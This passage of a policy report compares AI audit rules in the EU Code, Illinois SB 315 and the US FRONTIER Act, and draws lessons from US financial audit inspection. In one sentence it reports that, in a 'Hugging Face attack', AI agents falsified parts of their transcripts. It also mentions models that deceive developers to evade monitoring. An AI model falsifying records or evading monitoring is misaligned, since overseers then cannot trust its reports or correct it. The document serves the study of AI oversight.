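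Software can fill in settings such as temperature, which it already records, but someone has to write down who had the right to approve a report. Most of the fields that a person must fill in are short. An evaluator knows when it received a working model and who paid for the work, and it can copy the approval terms from its contract. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of STREAM's criteria also take only a few sentences, and suggest that developers and evaluators each complete the parts they know best. A small evaluator could reasonably publish the ten-field record for every audit and complete a full audit card or STREAM report only for the most important ones.

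Disclosure is risky mainly when it reveals the tests themselves. Questions about weapons could help an attacker, and published questions may end up in the training data of later models. ISED therefore recommends describing how a dangerous dataset was made instead of releasing it, and keeping part of any test set private. It adds that developers can generate new training material from the released questions, so evaluators may have to withhold a large share. Reed and colleagues argue that one example question, redacted if necessary, would still tell readers a good deal about a private test.

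These dangers are a weak reason to omit the other fields. The number of days an evaluator had, who paid it and whether the developer could approve its text would not help anyone build a weapon. Developers may still want to keep these details private for commercial reasons. An evaluator whose contract terms are confidential, as in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, would need permission to complete the ninth field.

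## Laws, public bodies and the enforcement of common rules

Under a voluntary arrangement, an evaluator needs the developer's permission to see confidential material, and often to publish its findings. A law can replace some of these permissions with rights and set fines for developers that refuse. In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice already called for outside evaluations, and in July members of Congress introduced a bill with two kinds of audit. These texts use similar terms for quite different work, so an audit that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

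### What the legal texts require

The EU row in the table combines the AI Act, which is binding, with the Code, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill. As of 9 September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on it after its referral to two House committees on 23 July.

| Text | Who must be audited | How often | Access | Minimum time | Who qualifies | What the developer publishes | Maximum penalty | From |
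|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with two exceptions | With each full risk assessment | "Adequate", including the version with the fewest safeguards | 20 business days "appropriate" for most tests | Independent evaluators with expertise in the risk and good security | A summary of its own report, where necessary | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties 2025, fines August 2026 |
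| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million a year | Yearly | Everything "reasonably necessary", unredacted | None | Competent auditors with no financial interest in the developer, or it in them | Summary and redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending within three years | Yearly | Materials, records, staff and systems | None | As in Illinois | As in Illinois | $1 million per violation per day | One year after enactment |
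| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending within three years | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | The same, unredacted | None | Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | Summary and redacted assessment | $1 million per violation per day | One year after the first licence |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | – | – | – | – | Its safety framework, and how far outside evaluators were involved | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
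| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | – | – | – | – | Its safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027 |

No text sets a binding minimum length for an audit. The Code comes closest, but it gives 20 business days only as an example. An evaluator in Illinois that received a week could argue that it lacked access to necessary material, but it could not cite a minimum number of days.

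The American texts also base coverage partly on revenue. A laboratory that spent billions training a frontier model but had no product to sell would be exempt from the audit requirements in both the Illinois text and the FRONTIER Act. The EU instead presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The American threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher.

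Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirmed in July that neither California nor New York required independent audits. The 2025 text of AB 1405, a California bill, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would list them publicly and take reports of misconduct. An early 2025 text of SB 813, another California bill, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify developers that volunteered, and would have given those developers some protection in lawsuits.

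### Checking promises and testing models

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. An auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

A developer might promise to test every new model for help with biological weapons and to add safeguards if the score exceeds 70%. An Illinois auditor would check whether the developer ran the test and acted on the score. The auditor would not have to rerun the test or decide whether 70% was too high. A developer with a modest framework could therefore pass more easily than one that promised a great deal and missed a deadline.

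The safety chapter of the EU Code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to have independent external evaluators assess each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. Signatories should give the evaluators enough time, computing power and engineering support, and, where appropriate, access to the model's chain of thought and internal activity. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without express permission, which addresses evaluators' worry that developers will train on their questions.

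One of the two exceptions lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a small margin, and the developer must not foresee any materially different danger. This exception saves scarce evaluators from retesting minor updates, but the developer makes the comparison itself.

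The other exception applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. This second 20-day period is for finding an evaluator, not for testing. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Since qualified evaluators are in short supply, developers could rely on this exception fairly often.

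The Code does not give the public a right to read the evaluator's report. Signatories publish summaries of their own framework and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Illinois is stricter on publication, because the developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the 269-page June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. That draft also contained a form of third-party audit, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The FRONTIER Act, a July bill, had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

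The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit of large developers that is almost the same as the one in Illinois. For very large developers, the bill would also have independent verification organisations (IVOs) judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, which is a harder question. In the earlier example, an IVO would have to decide whether the 70% threshold was low enough.

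The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator may be able to estimate how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but it has no obvious way to weigh that against better medicine or faster software development. Two competent IVOs could therefore agree on every measurement but disagree on whether the test is met.

### Redactions and incidents under the law

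Illinois lets the developer redact the audit report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. This requirement would be an improvement on OpenAI's monitoring exercise, where METR and Redwood could not disclose even the existence of redactions in their summary.

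However, Illinois officials have a right only to the redacted report. Legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted copies, because the law exempts copies held by the state from public records requests, but no clause on the audit requires a developer to provide one. An official who suspected that a developer had removed an embarrassing fact as a "trade secret" might have no unredacted copy to check.

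The FRONTIER Act deals with this better for the largest developers. An IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the department would see it before any redaction. The report would have to describe every material limit on scope, access or information. If the department, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the department would have 30 days to review it and could read the full text. The IVO could not start this review itself, although it would know best what the redacted passage said.

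The legal definition of an incident also affects what outsiders can investigate. Under the Illinois law, a loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, whereas the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control as an incident. The Illinois law also has a separate clause for models that deceive their developer to evade its monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In the Hugging Face attack, agents falsified parts of their transcripts, which might fall under that clause, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute it.

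After such an incident, the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment, with access to staff and systems. METR, by contrast, had to negotiate the scope of its work with OpenAI, and the agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would also have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The audit could therefore lead directly to a government decision, unlike the Illinois audit.

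### The European Commission's own powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. These powers come from the AI Act, so they also apply to developers that have not signed the Code.

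For a company with €20 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The same company could be fined $1 million for a first violation in Illinois, which may be less than the cost of the audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 30-day violation could cost it $30 million.

According to the European Commission, its AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them in the year before its enforcement powers began. It is doubtful that the office has enough staff to do more, such as using its right to evaluate models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

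### Federal reviews under an unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty calendar days contain about 21 weekdays, so the order allows roughly the time that is appropriate for most tests under the EU Code. But the order has a narrower purpose. The policy stated in the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* is largely about protecting information systems and American technology from attack and theft.

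Semafor reported that in August officials briefed a handful of companies on the framework for these reviews and told them the government would not publish it. Some in the industry worried that firms that had not been briefed would not volunteer for reviews they knew too little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

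In September, 28 organisations, from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government might need to withhold some parts, but asks it to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operation of the reviews. The letter also argues that Congress needs the framework while it writes its own rules, and that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage.

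Secrecy also makes the results almost impossible to compare. Suppose two developers each announce that the government reviewed their model before release. One gave officials the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards for 30 days, while the other gave them an early checkpoint with safeguards for ten days. Unless the developers disclose these details, a customer can't tell the two reviews apart, because there is no public procedure that defines a normal review. Outsiders can't check whether officials treated the two companies alike or changed the tests between reviews. Outside evaluators also can't repeat the government's work or deliberately cover what it left out.

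The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret, but it could still publish how long a review lasts, which model versions it requests, which risks it covers and what happens after a bad result.

Publishing the procedure would not answer every objection. While the order was still under discussion, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She also objected to letting companies help design their own review.

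The White House Accord of 29 September is a public promise that nobody can enforce. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. If each signatory chooses its own auditor and negotiates its own terms, all six could keep the promise with different kinds of audit. OpenAI's November agreements, which the company linked to the Accord, already include four kinds of audit.

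### Accreditation, standards and recognition

A government can accredit evaluators, so that only approved organisations may carry out a required audit. AB 1405's enrolment is a light version, since being on the public list shows only that an auditor exists and has provided some information, not that its work is good. The FRONTIER Act's licences are stricter, because an applicant would have to show independence from the AI industry, list its staff's qualifications and submit a plan with its tests and methods.

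Under the bill, the Commerce Department would revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended adequate fixes. This would give IVOs a reason to look hard for problems. It could also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to avoid later blame, and readers might then miss the important ones. The threat of losing the licence would matter more because the bill protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

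Accreditation determines who may audit, but auditors also need a common method. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for company accounts, but evaluators of frontier AI have little more than recent guidance and minimum conditions such as AEF-1. A standards body could write the missing rules and revise them regularly. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for assessments, while each IVO proposed its own benchmarks. Assessments would then be similar in coverage, but their scores might not be comparable.

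When governments recognize each other's rules, developers and evaluators can avoid repeating the same work. The Illinois law provides for one-way recognition, under which the state will designate federal laws, regulations or guidance with equivalent or stricter rules on incidents and audits. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules, in which case a breach of them also counts as a breach of the Illinois law. Under a separate bill from the Illinois General Assembly, a developer could meet one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU Code or by entering into certain testing agreements with a federal agency.

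Mutual recognition between the EU and Illinois would be harder to justify at present. The Illinois audit checks a developer's compliance with its framework and does not test any model, while an outside evaluation under the EU Code need not examine who in the company can stop a launch. If each government accepted the other's audit as a full substitute, developers could choose the easier one. The two governments could more safely recognise parts of each other's work, such as a security check of the evaluator or a test of one model on one risk.

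Someone has to check whether auditors follow common rules, and a supervisor can do this by inspecting a sample of their work. US financial auditing is the best-studied example, because the country moved from reviews by other auditors to inspections by a public body within a few years.

### US financial auditing before and after 2002

Before 2002, American accounting firms largely supervised one another. Under a programme run by their professional association, one firm reviewed another's quality controls about every three years. Reviewers had reason to be lenient, since the firm they examined might later examine them. Within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001, Deloitte completed a peer review of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and gave the firm a clean opinion.

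In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Any firm that audits a company listed in the US must register with the board, which writes auditing standards, inspects firms and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members. Its money comes mainly from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so neither the auditors nor their clients can cut off the board's funding.

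The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, often the riskier ones, read the files and interview the staff. They judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion, but do not redo the audit. The board publishes the deficiencies it finds without naming the audited companies, and keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

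Sarbanes-Oxley also bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit and requires lead partners to rotate after five years. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its finance chief within a year, their former firm cannot audit that company, but AEF-1 has no such waiting period.

Several studies suggest that inspections improved audits. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compared companies whose audits became subject to inspection at different times. It found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits or losses after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

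Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the US, some in countries that allowed inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and others in countries that blocked them. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The comparison is especially useful because both groups were subject to American listing rules, although the countries may have differed in other ways.

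DeFond and Lennox (2011) found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* that over 600 small auditors left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). These auditors were generally worse than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to receive a warning from their new auditor that they might not survive. Part of the improvement in audit quality therefore probably came from weak auditors leaving.

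These studies rely on indirect signs, such as share prices and warnings, rather than checking whether an audit reached the right conclusion. The US also changed many rules at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of inspections. In 2023, inspectors still found that the auditor had insufficient evidence for its opinion in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, though this is not the rate for all audits because inspectors favor riskier ones.

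Staff at the PCAOB leaked confidential lists of planned inspections to KPMG, which used them to improve its files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams. In AI audits, a developer could learn from a similar leak which logs or models an inspector planned to examine.

### How far the comparison goes

Financial audits and frontier AI audits are most alike in their incentives, since the company usually chooses the auditor and often pays it. Companies continued to pay their own auditors under the PCAOB, but the evidence suggests that audits improved once an outsider could inspect them. This is a reason to inspect evaluators of frontier AI even if nobody sets up a common fund to pay them.

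The exit of 600 auditors is a less encouraging precedent for AI audits. The American companies they audited could move to better firms, but only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate frontier AI. If rules drove out the weakest third of these, there might be nobody left to test for some risks.

Financial auditors also had detailed accounting rules long before 2002. An inspector could ask whether the auditor had followed an established method for checking sales or debts. An AI inspector would have to judge whether a test for hidden goals was adequate while researchers still disagree about how to design one.

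Feedback on audit quality is also scarcer in AI than in financial auditing. Companies correct their accounts or go bankrupt often enough for researchers to compare auditors by their mistakes. A catastrophe caused by AI may never happen, and waiting for one would be a terrible way to measure audit quality. A supervisor could instead give evaluators models with planted faults, as in auditing games, and record how many they find.

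The PCAOB is also expensive, with a budget of about $400 million in 2025, some 40 times that of the US centre for testing AI models. It oversees the auditors of thousands of companies, so an inspector for AI evaluators could be far smaller, but the inspector would have to compete with developers for people who understand the models. The FRONTIER Act is a first step towards such inspection because it lets the Commerce Department order a new assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, but its licensing provisions do not set a schedule of routine inspections.

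The PCAOB took much longer to establish inspections abroad than in the United States. Chinese authorities kept its inspectors out of audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong until 2022, two years after Congress passed a law that threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. Governments may guard the details of frontier models at least as closely as company accounts.

### Fixing standards now or letting practice settle

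Responses to drafts of the EU Code differed on external evaluation. A submission in the German Bundestag's public lobby register objected to giving external evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. It argued that these demands went far beyond "still-evolving norms", under which developers give selected assessors access on strict terms. It also said the Code should recognise a variety of approaches. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed the requirement for external evaluations, saying that they bring necessary expertise and build trust that the results are objective.

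The first draft, quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*, called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The final Code is a compromise that keeps outside testing but adds the two exceptions. It calls for "adequate" access and for developers to consider the security risks of deeper access.

The best argument for waiting is that a detailed law can preserve a mistake. If legislators had fixed a harness or token budget in 2025, evaluators might still have to use it on models that perform far better with a better harness or more tokens. Even a flexible rule can go wrong, as the FRONTIER Act shows. Under the bill, the Commerce Department must review the thresholds at least every two years and take account of more efficient training, but it may only raise them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a tenth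 of the computing power, the department could not lower the threshold to cover them.

The "still-evolving norms" are largely the terms that developers have been willing to grant. Without a legal minimum, short audits could become standard simply because they suit release schedules. Financial auditors had decades to improve peer review, yet Arthur Andersen still received a clean result.

Legislators can set terms for an audit's length, its funding, what the developer withholds and who can review redactions without choosing a scientific method, such as a particular test for deception. Rules on benchmarks, harnesses and passing scores are better left to a body that can change them every few months. Illinois partly follows this approach by setting rules on independence and publication but referring to best practice for the method. The audit duty begins in 2028, which gives evaluators about a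 year and a half from the law's enactment to develop that practice. Some industry groups still oppose the audit itself, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*.
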